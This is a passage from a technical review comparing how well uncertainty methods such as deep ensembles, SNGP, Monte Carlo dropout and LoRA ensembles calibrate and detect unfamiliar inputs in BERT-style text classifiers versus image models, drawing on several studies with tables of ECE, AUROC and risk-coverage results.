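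The table below compares plain single models with ensembles because all three groups measured both. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes. CLINC contains requests to a digital assistant, and SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Lower ECE and higher AUROC are better.

| Study | Model and familiar data | ECE, plain | ECE, ensemble | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC, plain | AUROC, ensemble |
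|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 1.1% | CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.914 |
| Liu | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 10.7% | 4.1% | CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.814 |
| Liu | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.2% | 1.7% | Not tested | – | – |
| Liu | BERT, CLINC | 2.4% | 1.3% | Requests outside the assistant's services | 0.897 | 0.964 |
| Mühlematter | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 14.5% | 10.0% | CIFAR-10 | 0.756 | 0.790 |
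| Mühlematter | Vision transformer, skin lesions | 13.9% | 10.5% | Not tested | – | – |
| Mühlematter | BERT, SST-2 | 6.4% | 4.7% | Not tested | – | – |
| Lafage | Vision transformer, ImageNet | 1% | 3% | Similar images | 0.780 | 0.788 |
| Lafage | Vision transformer, ImageNet | 1% | 3% | Very different images | 0.908 | 0.921 |
| Lafage | BERT, SST-2 | 5% | 4% | Other kinds of text | 0.702 | 0.748 |

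Lafage and colleagues label the calibration column in their image results "%", but values such as 0.01 look like fractions, so this report gives 0.01 as 1%. The members of their BERT "ensemble" share most of their weights, so it is not a full ensemble.

### The SNGP study

Liu and colleagues used convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, for photographs. For text, they fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on CLINC, which covers 150 services with 150 example sentences each. CLINC also has 1,500 requests that fit none of the services, where an assistant should hold back instead of picking one. Their ensembles had ten members, and they averaged the results of every experiment over ten random seeds, or starting points for training.

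The plain models start almost level. With an AUROC of 0.893, the CIFAR-10 model is more confident about the unfamiliar photograph in 10.7% of pairs. For BERT on CLINC the figure is 10.3%. The methods then have very different effects:

| Share of pairs in the wrong order | Plain | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 10.7% | 9.7% | 8.6% | 9.8% |
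| BERT on CLINC | 10.3% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 3.1% |

SNGP removes 70% of BERT's ranking mistakes but only 8% of the image model's. The ensemble removes 65% of BERT's and 20% of the image model's. An ensemble of SNGP models gives the best result on both tests, with AUROCs of 0.973 for text and 0.920 for images.

Calibration doesn't show the same split. The ensemble cuts the ECE by 61% on CIFAR-10, 62% on CIFAR-100, 47% on ImageNet and 46% on CLINC. SNGP cuts it by 39%, 72%, 59% and 42%. BERT's reductions are near the low end, but each is close to that of at least one image model. The ECE figures for text and images aren't fully comparable, though, because Liu and colleagues used only familiar images for photographs but included requests outside the assistant's services for CLINC. Such requests have no correct label among the 150, so the similar starting values of 2.8% and 2.4% are weaker evidence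 of equal calibration than they seem.

Encoder models can differ enough to form a useful ensemble even when they start from the same pre-trained weights. On CLINC, averaging ten such BERT models nearly halved the ECE and removed most of the ranking mistakes.

The methods slow both types of model by similar factors. In the 2020 version of the study, Liu and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 network took 3.9 milliseconds per image on its own, 27.1 with dropout, 38.1 as an ensemble and 6.3 with SNGP. The ensemble took about ten times as long as the plain network, compared with eight times for BERT, and SNGP took 1.6 times as long, compared with 1.7 for BERT.

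### Is the larger gain on text real?

The contrast between 70% and 8% depends heavily on which unfamiliar pictures the researchers chose. CIFAR-100 is a hard test for a CIFAR-10 model because some of its classes closely resemble those in CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 model on photographs of house numbers, where SNGP lowered the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 5.4% to 4.0%, and on pictures of textures, where the share fell from 9.8% to 4.1%. The texture result is a 58% reduction, fairly close to the 70% on CLINC. The CLINC requests may be closer in difficulty to the textures than to CIFAR-100, but there is no common scale for comparing them.

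In the 2020 version of the study, the image model gained almost as much as BERT. Liu and colleagues redid the image experiments for the 2022 version but kept the CLINC results from 2020. For unfamiliar photographs, the 2020 version reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that get flagged. A perfect AUPR is 1. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, SNGP raised the AUPR from the plain network's 0.835 to 0.905, which closes 42% of the distance to a perfect score. On CLINC, SNGP raised it from 0.757 to 0.880, which closes 51%. AUPR depends on how many of the test inputs are unfamiliar, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable, but they are far closer than 8% and 70%.

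The older image results also used a different uncertainty score, the Dempster-Shafer score:

u = K / [K + exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here K is the number of classes and z_k is the logit of class k. This score depends on the overall level of the logits and falls when they all rise together, whereas softmax confidence does not. For example, if a model has three classes and all three logits are 0, the score is 3/(3 + 3) = 0.5. If all three are 3, it is 3/(3 + 60.3), or about 0.05. The softmax confidence is one third in both cases.

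The image gain looks much smaller in the 2022 version, and the retraining and the change from AUPR to AUROC are more likely reasons than the choice of score. In the 2022 appendix, Liu and colleagues also applied the Dempster-Shafer score to the new image models. On CIFAR-100 pictures, the AUROC was 0.894 for the plain network and 0.903 for SNGP, almost the same as with softmax confidence. The score did help SNGP on house numbers, raising its AUROC from 0.960 to 0.982.

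Training length may also have affected the results. According to the 2022 appendix, SNGP worked better on CLINC with 40 passes through the training data and a smaller step size, compared with 150 passes for "the original BERT model". If the plain BERT in the comparison had the longer training, that may explain some of its disadvantage, since longer training can make a network overconfident, as Guo and colleagues saw in an image classifier. For photographs, SNGP was trained slightly longer than the original network, with 250 passes compared with 200.

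### Which part of SNGP helps?

SNGP combines a Gaussian process output layer with spectral normalization, which limits how far a layer can stretch distances. When Liu and colleagues tested each part alone, the output layer accounted for nearly all the improvement on photographs in the 2022 experiments. With that layer alone, the CIFAR-10 model had an ECE of 1.7% and an AUROC of 0.902 for telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, the same as full SNGP.

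On CLINC, the output layer alone raised BERT's AUROC from 0.897 to 0.941 but made calibration much worse, increasing the ECE from 2.4% to 7.5%. Adding normalization lowered the ECE to 1.4% and raised the AUROC to 0.969, a surprisingly large effect given that only BERT's pooler was normalized.

In the 2020 experiments, normalization helped with photographs as well as text. The CIFAR-10 model had an ECE of 2.9% with the output layer alone and 1.8% with the output layer and normalization together. A practitioner using the method with BERT should still include both parts, since the only results for BERT favor the combination.

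### Blurred photographs have no counterpart on CLINC

A model's inputs can also drift gradually away from its training data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) is an earlier comparison across types of data under this kind of shift. Liu and colleagues followed its set-up for photographs, using test sets with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths.

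On corrupted pictures, the plain CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 79.0%, and its ECE rose from 2.8% to 15.3%. The ensemble and SNGP limited the ECE to 9.2% and 9.9%. The differences were larger on CIFAR-100, where the plain network had an ECE of 25.8%, the ensemble 14.6% and SNGP 6.0%, although all three classified only 55% to 58% of the pictures correctly. Combining SNGP with an ensemble lowered the ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures to 4.2%.

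Liu and colleagues did not run an equivalent test on misspelled or otherwise altered requests. Their results show that these methods hold up better than a plain model on degraded photographs, but not whether the same is true of BERT on degraded text.

### Pre-trained transformers on both sides

Mühlematter and colleagues compared models that are more alike. Their vision transformer and BERT are both transformers that were pre-trained and then adapted to a task. The vision transformer has 87 million parameters and BERT has 110 million.

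Their own method builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each pre-trained weight matrix W₀ and trains only a small correction, the product of two narrow matrices B and A. An ensemble can share the frozen weights and give each member i its own correction:

h_i = W₀x + B_i A_i x

Here x is the input to the layer and h_i is the layer's output for member i. A 768 × 768 matrix has about 590,000 weights. With a rank of 8, B is 768 × 8 and A is 8 × 768, so the correction has about 12,300 weights. Sixteen vision transformers built this way need 1.12 times the parameters of a single model, instead of 16 times. Every member still has to process each input, but the members can run at the same time. Processing one image took 14.8 milliseconds, compared with about 83 for sixteen separate models run one after another.

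An ordinary ensemble, in which every member has a full set of trained weights, cut the ECE by 27% for BERT on SST-2, by 31% for the vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and by 24% on photographs of skin lesions. These similar reductions are among the best evidence that ensembles work as well for text as for images, at least for calibration.

The LoRA ensemble improved calibration more on images than on text. On SST-2, it lowered BERT's ECE by 41%, from 6.4% to 3.8%. It lowered ECE by 76% on CIFAR-100 (from 14.5% to 3.5%) and by 73% on skin lesions (from 13.9% to 3.7%). The ensembles for these two image sets had 16 members and the one for SST-2 had eight, but size is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 5,089 species, a LoRA ensemble of four members cut ECE by 85%, from 29.3% to 4.5%.

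Much of the benefit on images came from LoRA rather than the ensemble. A single vision transformer with LoRA had an ECE of 1.4% on CIFAR-100, better than the whole LoRA ensemble. On SST-2, a single BERT with LoRA had an ECE of 5.9%, hardly better than the plain model's 6.4%, and its accuracy was almost one point lower. Mühlematter and colleagues suggest that training fewer weights may improve calibration. If so, BERT benefited less from this than the vision transformers did. BERT had more weights to train because the LoRA rank was 64 for SST-2 and 8 for CIFAR-100, but this may not explain the difference, since the rank was also 64 for iNaturalist, where LoRA lowered a single model's ECE from 29.3% to 9.6%.

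On skin lesions, Mühlematter and colleagues also found that the members of an ordinary ensemble stayed close to their shared pre-trained weights, while those of the LoRA ensemble moved further apart and disagreed more often. They did not report this analysis for BERT, where the ordinary ensemble was slightly more accurate than the LoRA ensemble, at 93.2% against 92.7%.

### Dropout and SNGP depend on the model

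Monte Carlo dropout gave uneven results in the same study. It lowered the vision transformer's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 14.5% to 5.5% without losing accuracy. For BERT, the ECE fell only from 6.4% to 6.1%, while accuracy fell from 92.5% to 84.9%. On recordings of everyday sounds, it raised the ECE from 3.9% to 8.7%.

The most likely explanation for the fall in BERT's accuracy is Mühlematter and colleagues' implementation of dropout, which followed a method that other researchers had designed for vision transformers. Dropout probably does not reduce accuracy on text in general. Liu and colleagues found an accuracy loss of only 0.4 points on CLINC, and Lafage and colleagues found none on SST-2, the same data that Mühlematter and colleagues used. The implementation also did badly at detecting unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its AUROC was 0.57 on CIFAR-10 and 0.52 on house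 numbers, close to guessing, while the plain model had 0.76 on both.

With SNGP, the vision transformer classified only 32% of the CIFAR-100 pictures correctly, compared with 77% without it. Liu and colleagues had lost almost no accuracy when they used SNGP with a convolutional network on the same pictures. Mühlematter and colleagues suggest that attention is the cause, because it breaks SNGP's mathematical assumptions. But Liu and colleagues also got SNGP to work on BERT, whose attention layers they left unchanged, so the failure on the vision transformer has more to do with the network's design and implementation details than with the difference between pictures and words.

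### A much weaker BERT

Lafage and colleagues also used the smaller BERT, but fine-tuned it on SST-2. The plain model had an AUROC of 0.702 for detecting unfamiliar text, compared with 0.897 on CLINC. It was more confident about the unfamiliar text than the familiar text in 30% of pairs, almost three times as often as BERT on CLINC. Dropout raised the AUROC to 0.722.

The method Lafage and colleagues list as a deep ensemble reached 0.748. To save computing time, they fine-tuned one BERT and trained three classifiers on top of it, so the only input to all three is the same summary vector for a given text. If BERT turns an unfamiliar text into a vector typical of a positive review, none of the classifiers can detect that the text is unfamiliar. An ensemble of separately fine-tuned BERT models would give each member its own vector and might do better.

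Their image ensemble was much more thorough, with three vision transformers trained separately, including the pre-training on 13 million pictures. Even so, the AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.780 to 0.788 for unfamiliar pictures similar to those in ImageNet and from 0.908 to 0.921 for very different ones. The share of wrongly ordered pairs fell by 4% and 14%, compared with 16% for BERT with its three classifiers. The image ensemble was also slightly worse calibrated than the single model until they applied temperature scaling, which brought the ECE back to about 1%.

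BERT's low scores partly reflect what the test counted as unfamiliar. Some of the unfamiliar texts were reviews of things other than films, and others came from tasks unrelated to sentiment. A model trained on film reviews may classify a kettle review correctly and with justified confidence. That confidence lowers the AUROC, although it wouldn't be a problem for an operator who only wanted correct labels. The published result averages both kinds of text together, so it doesn't show how much of the low scores comes from texts the model could have classified correctly.

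SST-2 is also a small test, with only 872 sentences of familiar data. Researchers commonly use its validation set because the official test set has no public labels. The plain BERT misclassified 65 sentences and the version with three classifiers misclassified 61, a difference of only four. Lafage and colleagues give one figure per method for BERT, without a range over repeated runs. The order of the three methods is plausible, since Liu and colleagues found the same order on CLINC, but the gaps between them may differ in another run.

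### What changes along with the modality

All of these comparisons change more than the type of data. In the SNGP study, the image models are convolutional networks trained only on the photographs for their task, while BERT is a transformer pre-trained on billions of words before it was trained on user requests. A good result for BERT could come from its design or its pre-training, and a vision transformer with similar pre-training might have done just as well.

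The number of classes also differs between datasets, which can affect results greatly. Liu and colleagues used the same type of network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The plain network's ECE was 2.8% with CIFAR-10's ten classes and 10.7% with CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a tenth as many pictures for each. The AUROC on house numbers was 0.946 for CIFAR-10 and 0.799 for CIFAR-100. CLINC has 150 classes and SST-2 has two, so comparing either with an image set mixes the effects of modality and task.

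The comparison also depends on how difficult the unfamiliar inputs are. The plain CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 0.893 on CIFAR-100, 0.902 on textures, 0.946 on house numbers and 0.981 on random noise. It therefore scored lower on CIFAR-100 than BERT did on CLINC (0.897), but higher on the other three sets. BERT's results differ more between CLINC and SST-2 than the image network's do across these four sets.

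Liu and colleagues also tested a third type of data, DNA. They trained a small convolutional network to identify ten kinds of bacteria from their DNA, then tested whether it could detect 60 other kinds. DNA is a sequence of symbols, like text, but the comparison is only partial because this network had none of BERT's pre-training on language. The AUROC rose only from 0.640 to 0.671 with the ensemble and to 0.672 with SNGP, so the large gains on CLINC do not extend to every model of symbol sequences.

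Mühlematter and colleagues kept more of these factors alike than the others did, by using pre-trained transformers of similar size for text and images. But they tested BERT only on familiar film reviews, so the most closely matched comparison of text and image models doesn't cover unfamiliar text.

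## Why might text and images differ?

Comparisons so far show no consistent gap between text and images, but there are several reasons to expect one. Language encoders usually start from the same pre-trained weights, words are discrete while pixel values can change gradually, people often disagree about how to label a text, and language models can be very large. Researchers have tested the effects of shared pre-training and size, though mostly on models other than BERT. The arguments about words and labels are still largely conjecture. No experiment below varies one of these factors while holding everything else constant across text and images.

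### Shared pre-training

An ensemble reveals model uncertainty only where its members disagree. Copies of BERT fine-tuned from one checkpoint start from the same representation of language, so if that representation doesn't distinguish two kinds of text, every copy will probably confuse them. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) reports that such copies tend to stay close to the pre-trained weights, so averaging the copies brings only a marginal gain.

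*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct test, using reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Eisenstein and colleagues built their reward models on T5, a language model that combines an encoder with a text generator. They pre-trained T5 five times from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pre-trained model with five different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

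On familiar test data the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the smallest size, their accuracy on pairs of summaries averaged 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. They differed more when each had to pick the best of several new summaries:

| Parameters | Summaries to choose from | Same pick, shared pre-training | Same pick, separate pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 2 | 90% | 81% |
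| 220 million | 16 | 70% | 45% |
| 770 million | 2 | 89% | 78% |
| 770 million | 16 | 65% | 39% |
| 3 billion | 2 | 86% | 78% |
| 3 billion | 16 | 57% | 40% |

When the smallest reward models chose between two summaries, a new fine-tuning seed changed the choice in 10% of cases, and a new pre-training seed changed it in 19%. Ensembles benefited from this extra variety. When the largest reward models chose among 64 summaries, a bigger reward model compared each chosen summary with an ordinary one. It scored the chosen summary higher 85.3% of the time for a single model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pre-training and 90% for an ensemble with separate pre-training.

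Even separate pre-training left errors that all members shared. After Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against such an ensemble, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. The members all gave lists high scores, so averaging their scores couldn't correct the mistake. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* provides similar evidence. Among ten public reward models, those built on Meta's Llama scored words about agency (roughly, achievement and independence) higher, while those built on Google's Gemma scored words about communion (roughly, care and belonging) higher. The difference persisted when the researchers varied the source and amount of preference data.

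How much disagreement does a shared history cost? Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured this on small models that predict text character by character. They stopped a training run at some point, made copies, and let each copy continue on the same remaining text in a different order. Compared with models trained separately from the start, the copies lost this share of their disagreement:

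share lost ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Here b is the amount of training before the split and T is the total. Copies that split halfway through training lose about 63% of their disagreement, and those that split with a tenth of the training left lose about 82%. LoRA, which trains only small corrections to frozen weights, cut the disagreement by a further factor of two to four.

The formula can't be applied to BERT, because these copies kept training on the same task, while fine-tuning trains BERT on a new one. It also fails at the end of training. If b equals T, the copies are identical and must have lost all their disagreement, but the formula gives a loss of only 86%.

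Some evidence, however, suggests that shared pre-training would limit image ensembles more than text ensembles. *Multi-CLS BERT* (2022) cites several studies in which the starting weights and the order of examples markedly affected how well fine-tuned BERT models generalize, especially with little training data. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) reports little variation between training runs of pre-trained vision transformers and contrasts this with BERT's instability.

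Both observations can be true, since runs may differ because some went badly. That kind of variety is of little use in an ensemble. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a training reward for disagreement between their models, disagreement rose, but the individual models got worse and most of the gain disappeared. Changing the members' structure may work better. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) describes ensembles whose members each lack different attention heads. Varying the order of the data and the randomness of training added almost no diversity, but varying the random seed for removing heads brought diversity close to that of an ordinary deep ensemble.

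Shared pre-training reduces disagreement, at least in reward models and next-token predictors, but it does not explain a gap between text and images well. Vision transformers also start from pre-trained weights, and the theory predicts that ensembles should help BERT less than image networks trained from scratch, which did not happen on the digital-assistant requests. Researchers could test the theory on BERT itself using *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which provides BERT models from many pre-training seeds. They could fine-tune these models on one classification task and compare ensembles with shared and separate pre-training.

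### Words change in jumps

A photograph is a grid of numbers, so a researcher can blur it gradually until nobody can tell what it shows. The meaning of a sentence can't be changed gradually in the same way. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" in "This medicine is safe for children" reverses the meaning, and there is no sentence halfway between the two. Yet rewording a sentence completely can leave its label unchanged.

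Uncertainty could be harder to estimate in text because changing one word can change the correct label, while many larger changes leave it the same. Distance-based methods such as SNGP work best when similar inputs have similar labels and unfamiliar inputs lie far from familiar ones. In text, the number of changed words is a poor guide to how far a classifier's vectors should move. The classifier may also give less warning as its inputs drift, because a single change can turn an easy text into a misleading one.

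The argument is plausible but largely untested, and it has weak points. After its embedding layer, BERT works only with vectors of continuous numbers. Researchers can also degrade text gradually, for example by misspelling a growing share of its words or mixing in sentences on another topic. To test the argument, they could degrade text in this way and blur images until accuracy fell equally on both, then compare how far confidence fell.

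Models with discrete inputs can still disagree more on unfamiliar material. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the members of language model ensembles disagreed more on written music, chemical formulas, chess games and mathematical proofs in computer code than on ordinary web text, in some cases several times as much. But these models were predicting the next token, which gives them far more ways to disagree than a classifier with two labels has.

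### Does confidence fade with distance?

Gradual change matters in theory as well as in experiments. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) proves that many networks settle on a fixed level of uncertainty as an input moves ever further from the training data. The proof covers networks built with ReLU, a function that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

1. As long as the same units stay active, a ReLU network is just a linear formula: logits = Vx + a. Here x is the list of input features, V is a matrix of slopes and a is a list of constants. There are finitely many patterns of active units, so the network divides all possible inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a.
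2. If one feature keeps growing and the others stay fixed, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The regions are convex, so a straight path can't leave one and come back to it later.
3. In that last region every logit rises or falls at a constant rate, provided that V has no zero entries. Softmax then flattens out, and the probabilities stop changing. If the slopes also differ between classes, the class with the largest slope wins and its confidence approaches 1.

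Suppose the logits of two classes in the last region are 0.5x + 1 and 0.2x + 2, so the gap between them is 0.3x − 1. At x = 10 the gap is 2 and the confidence is 88%. The confidence rises to 99.3% at x = 20 and almost 100% at x = 100, though the training data may not have included any value above 10.

The theorem extends to ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Every member's probabilities settle, so the averaged maximum probability, the variance, the entropy and BALD settle too, though not necessarily at low values. If half the members end up giving one class a probability of 1 and the other half do the same for another class, BALD stays at ln 2 (0.69 nats), the maximum for two classes. Ulmer and Cinà accept that a diverse ensemble could in theory flag distant inputs this way, but point to experiments in which such methods failed to do so reliably.

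The condition on V fails when an input moves parallel to a boundary between classes, because the logits stop depending on the feature that is growing. In a toy problem with two features, Ulmer and Cinà found a zero entry at about 6.3% of the plotted points, all in one corner. The theorem also covers only movement along a single feature.

BERT does not meet the theorem's conditions. It uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether the result extends to it. They also leave out discrete features, and words can't be scaled up like numbers. BERT's vocabulary and maximum text length are finite, so its inputs can't grow indefinitely. Attention multiplies vectors by one another, so the linear formula doesn't hold, and layer normalization repeatedly rescales the vectors to a standard size. The original BERT's pooler also keeps each number in the summary vector between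 −1 and 1, so the logits are bounded.

BERT can still be overconfident, since a gap of just 5 between its two logits gives 99.3% confidence. An unfamiliar text can produce that gap without being extreme in any measurable sense. The theorem also doesn't separate text from images very well, because vision transformers commonly use GELU, attention and layer normalization too, and pixels have a maximum brightness. It fits best when a ReLU network's inputs are numbers with no clear upper limit, such as a patient's laboratory results.

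### Disputed labels

People usually agree on whether a photograph shows a cat or a truck, but less often on whether a comment is toxic or a joke is hostile. If such disagreements are more common in text, more of a text classifier's uncertainty will be data uncertainty, and there will be less model uncertainty for other methods to detect.

Suppose 70 of 100 annotators call a comment toxic. The best possible prediction is 0.7, which still has an expected log loss of 0.611 nats (the average of −ln p over the annotators' labels). A prediction of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.765. A better model could remove only the difference of 0.154, known as regret, which is 20% of the total.

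One label per item isn't enough to separate these parts. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (July 2026), Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues used image collections in which several people had labelled each picture. One collection had about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. They treated the spread of the labels as the true probabilities and computed the regret of models with fourteen uncertainty methods.

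Image labels are disputed too. Regret made up 69% of the expected loss on the small photographs. On eight more specialized collections, of subjects such as plankton and tree species, it made up 44% to 71% when the models had trained on one label per picture, and 5% to 62% when they had trained on the full spread of labels. The balance between data and model uncertainty therefore varies widely among image tasks and depends on the training labels. Paplhám and colleagues tested no text, so their results don't establish whether text has more data uncertainty than images. Finding out would require the same calculation on text collections with many labels per item.

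Their study also gives a reason to doubt any overall verdict on text and images. On the small photographs, they ranked the fourteen methods by how well each found inputs with high regret, and again by how well each detected unfamiliar pictures. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.18 for similar pictures and 0.04 for very different ones, where 1 would mean the same order. The regret ranking had a much higher correlation with the ranking for selective prediction, at 0.96, but this fell to 0.25 on one collection of tree pictures after training on the full spread of labels.

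Disputed labels should affect selective prediction and the detection of unfamiliar inputs differently. In selective prediction, it makes sense for the model to withhold a low-confidence prediction on a disputed comment, because it has a good chance of being wrong. In detecting unfamiliar inputs, the same low confidence causes a false alarm if the comment is typical of the training data. Softmax confidence could therefore look good at selective prediction and poor at detection on a text task with many disputed labels. This is a prediction from the definitions of the two tasks, and the image results alone can't confirm it for text.

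### Do larger models hide their uncertainty?

Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that a large network may behave like an ensemble by averaging the contributions of many internal parts. If so, several large networks would make similar predictions because each has already averaged out the differences among its parts. Measured model uncertainty would then collapse even if those parts still differed.

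Suppose the probability of "toxic" varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average of a real ensemble of 16 independent runs then has a standard deviation of only 0.2/√16 = 0.05. Several such averages will therefore differ little from each other, even though the runs within each ensemble differ as much as before.

Kirsch demonstrated this by sorting 24 image networks into larger and larger groups and comparing the groups' average predictions on unfamiliar photographs. As the groups grew, disagreement between them fell and detection of the unfamiliar photographs got slightly worse. Larger groups also meant fewer groups to compare, which by itself lowers the measured disagreement, but disagreement still fell in a toy problem where the number of groups stayed at ten.

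One hypothesis is that single networks do the same thing internally. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and made the hidden layers up to 128 times wider. Accuracy stayed near 98%, while the average BALD score fell from 0.040 to 0.010 on digits and from 0.228 to 0.110 on pictures of clothing, which the networks were not trained on. Although the scores shrank, they still ranked clothing above digits about as well, with the AUROC rising slightly from 0.824 to 0.848. An alarm threshold of 0.15 would catch the average clothing picture with the narrow networks but miss it with the wide ones, so developers should set a new threshold whenever they change the size of a model.

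Kirsch also extracted ten different sub-networks from a single wide network. Their average BALD score on clothing was 0.086, not far below the 0.114 of ten separately trained networks of the same width. This fits the idea of a hidden ensemble, but Kirsch says it does not prove the mechanism.

Other experiments show uncertainty falling slowly with model size, or not at all. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) found that model uncertainty in vision transformers falls as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent below 0.2. At that rate, a model ten times as large would have at least 63% as much uncertainty. In convolutional networks from 12 to 60 million parameters, uncertainty changed little with size when measured by Monte Carlo dropout and increased when measured by another method.

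The GPT-2 experiment in the same study used a language model, but trained it on sums such as (a + b) mod 97 rather than ordinary text. It varied the amount of training data but not the model's size, and uncertainty fell with more data, as it did for images. When Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a larger language model, on ordinary language tasks, its uncertainty stayed flat however much data they used. They suspect that pre-training on a huge amount of text had already determined most of what fine-tuning could change. This is the shared pre-training argument again, and they did not test it separately.

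Ravanbakhsh and colleagues provide better evidence on how the size of language models affects disagreement. Disagreement within their ensembles fell as a power of parameter count, with exponents between about 0.08 and 0.20, so a tenfold increase in parameters removes 17% to 37% of it. That is close to the range for vision transformers, although the two groups measured disagreement differently. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that disagreement did not collapse with size. Their reward models with 3 billion parameters agreed on the best of 16 summaries less often than those with 220 million.

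Size explains little of any difference between BERT and comparable image models. In the most closely matched comparison, the vision transformer and BERT were close in size, and even with an exponent of 0.20, size would account for less than a 5% difference between them.

### Agreement is not certainty

All the experiments on pre-training and size measure disagreement between models, which shows how much the answer depends on the training run. But uncertainty about the correct label appears in each model's probabilities. For example, if five models all give "toxic" a probability of 0.55, they agree completely, but each still assigns a 45% chance to that label being wrong.

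Calibration and ensemble disagreement can both miss some of a model's uncertainty. For example, suppose 60% of a help desk's messages are technical, 30% are billing and 10% are spam. A classifier that ignores the message and always gives those probabilities is perfectly calibrated, and any number of copies would agree. Yet reading the message would settle most cases, so much of the classifier's uncertainty is model uncertainty that an ensemble cannot detect. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this the invisible part. In their language models, it shrank faster with size than disagreement did, so disagreement revealed a growing share of the model uncertainty. The exact share depends on how predictable text is in principle, which they could only estimate.

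## Can the scores pick out the model's own mistakes?

On familiar text, ranking predictions by softmax confidence puts many of a model's mistakes near the bottom. Methods that run the model several times, such as dropout, usually do somewhat better, but the gain is often smaller than the differences between training runs. Softmax and dropout both miss mistakes the model makes confidently every time.

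### Why mistakes are harder to find than unfamiliar text

Vazhentsev and colleagues point out that a score for finding mistakes has to reflect data uncertainty as well as model uncertainty. Model uncertainty alone is enough for spotting unfamiliar text.

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) gives examples of both from comment moderation: raters who understand a comment or the guidelines differently, and new words or misspellings.

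Suppose every dropout pass gives a disputed comment a 0.5 probability of being toxic. BALD is zero because the passes agree, so the comment ranks among the safest, even though the classifier has an even chance of being wrong. The 2021 study instead uses p(1 − p), where p is the average probability. This gives the disputed comment 0.25, the highest possible score. If half of the passes rate a comment with new slang 0.9 and the other half rate it 0.1, its score is also 0.25.

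*Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) reports better selective prediction with a score that combines the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Two encoders in 2022

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared the methods on three classification tasks, which were classifying film reviews (SST-2), judging whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC), and judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). They tested two successors of BERT, ELECTRA (110 million parameters) and DeBERTa (138 million), and ran each experiment six times with different random seeds. They trained on only a tenth of SST-2 to imitate a shortage of labelled data.

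The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, with the standard deviation over the six runs. The areas are not scaled between 0 and 1, so they can be compared only within a column. For dropout and the ensemble, the score is the averaged maximum probability.

| Method | ELECTRA, MRPC | ELECTRA, SST-2 | ELECTRA, CoLA | DeBERTa, MRPC | DeBERTa, SST-2 | DeBERTa, CoLA |
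|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 22.3 ± 8.1 | 17.9 ± 3.8 | 49.5 ± 3.7 | 19.4 ± 3.6 | 17.8 ± 3.9 | 64.1 ± 7.4 |
| Dropout, all layers | 14.4 ± 2.1 | 14.0 ± 2.2 | 43.0 ± 6.0 | 15.1 ± 3.9 | 13.6 ± 2.3 | 55.2 ± 3.8 |
| Dropout, last layer, varied selections | 21.8 ± 7.7 | 17.6 ± 3.0 | 47.9 ± 5.5 | 18.1 ± 3.3 | 17.7 ± 4.2 | 68.1 ± 6.3 |
| Ensemble of five | 13.0 ± 2.6 | 12.1 ± 1.3 | 43.7 ± 4.3 | 14.3 ± 3.5 | 10.8 ± 0.9 | 58.0 ± 0.9 |
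| Mahalanobis distance | 13.7 ± 1.3 | 13.1 ± 2.6 | 41.7 ± 1.5 | 14.7 ± 3.7 | 12.5 ± 2.0 | 55.3 ± 4.7 |
| Mahalanobis with spectral normalization | 13.4 ± 1.3 | 11.8 ± 1.3 | 40.1 ± 3.6 | 12.4 ± 1.1 | 11.1 ± 1.0 | 52.5 ± 1.4 |

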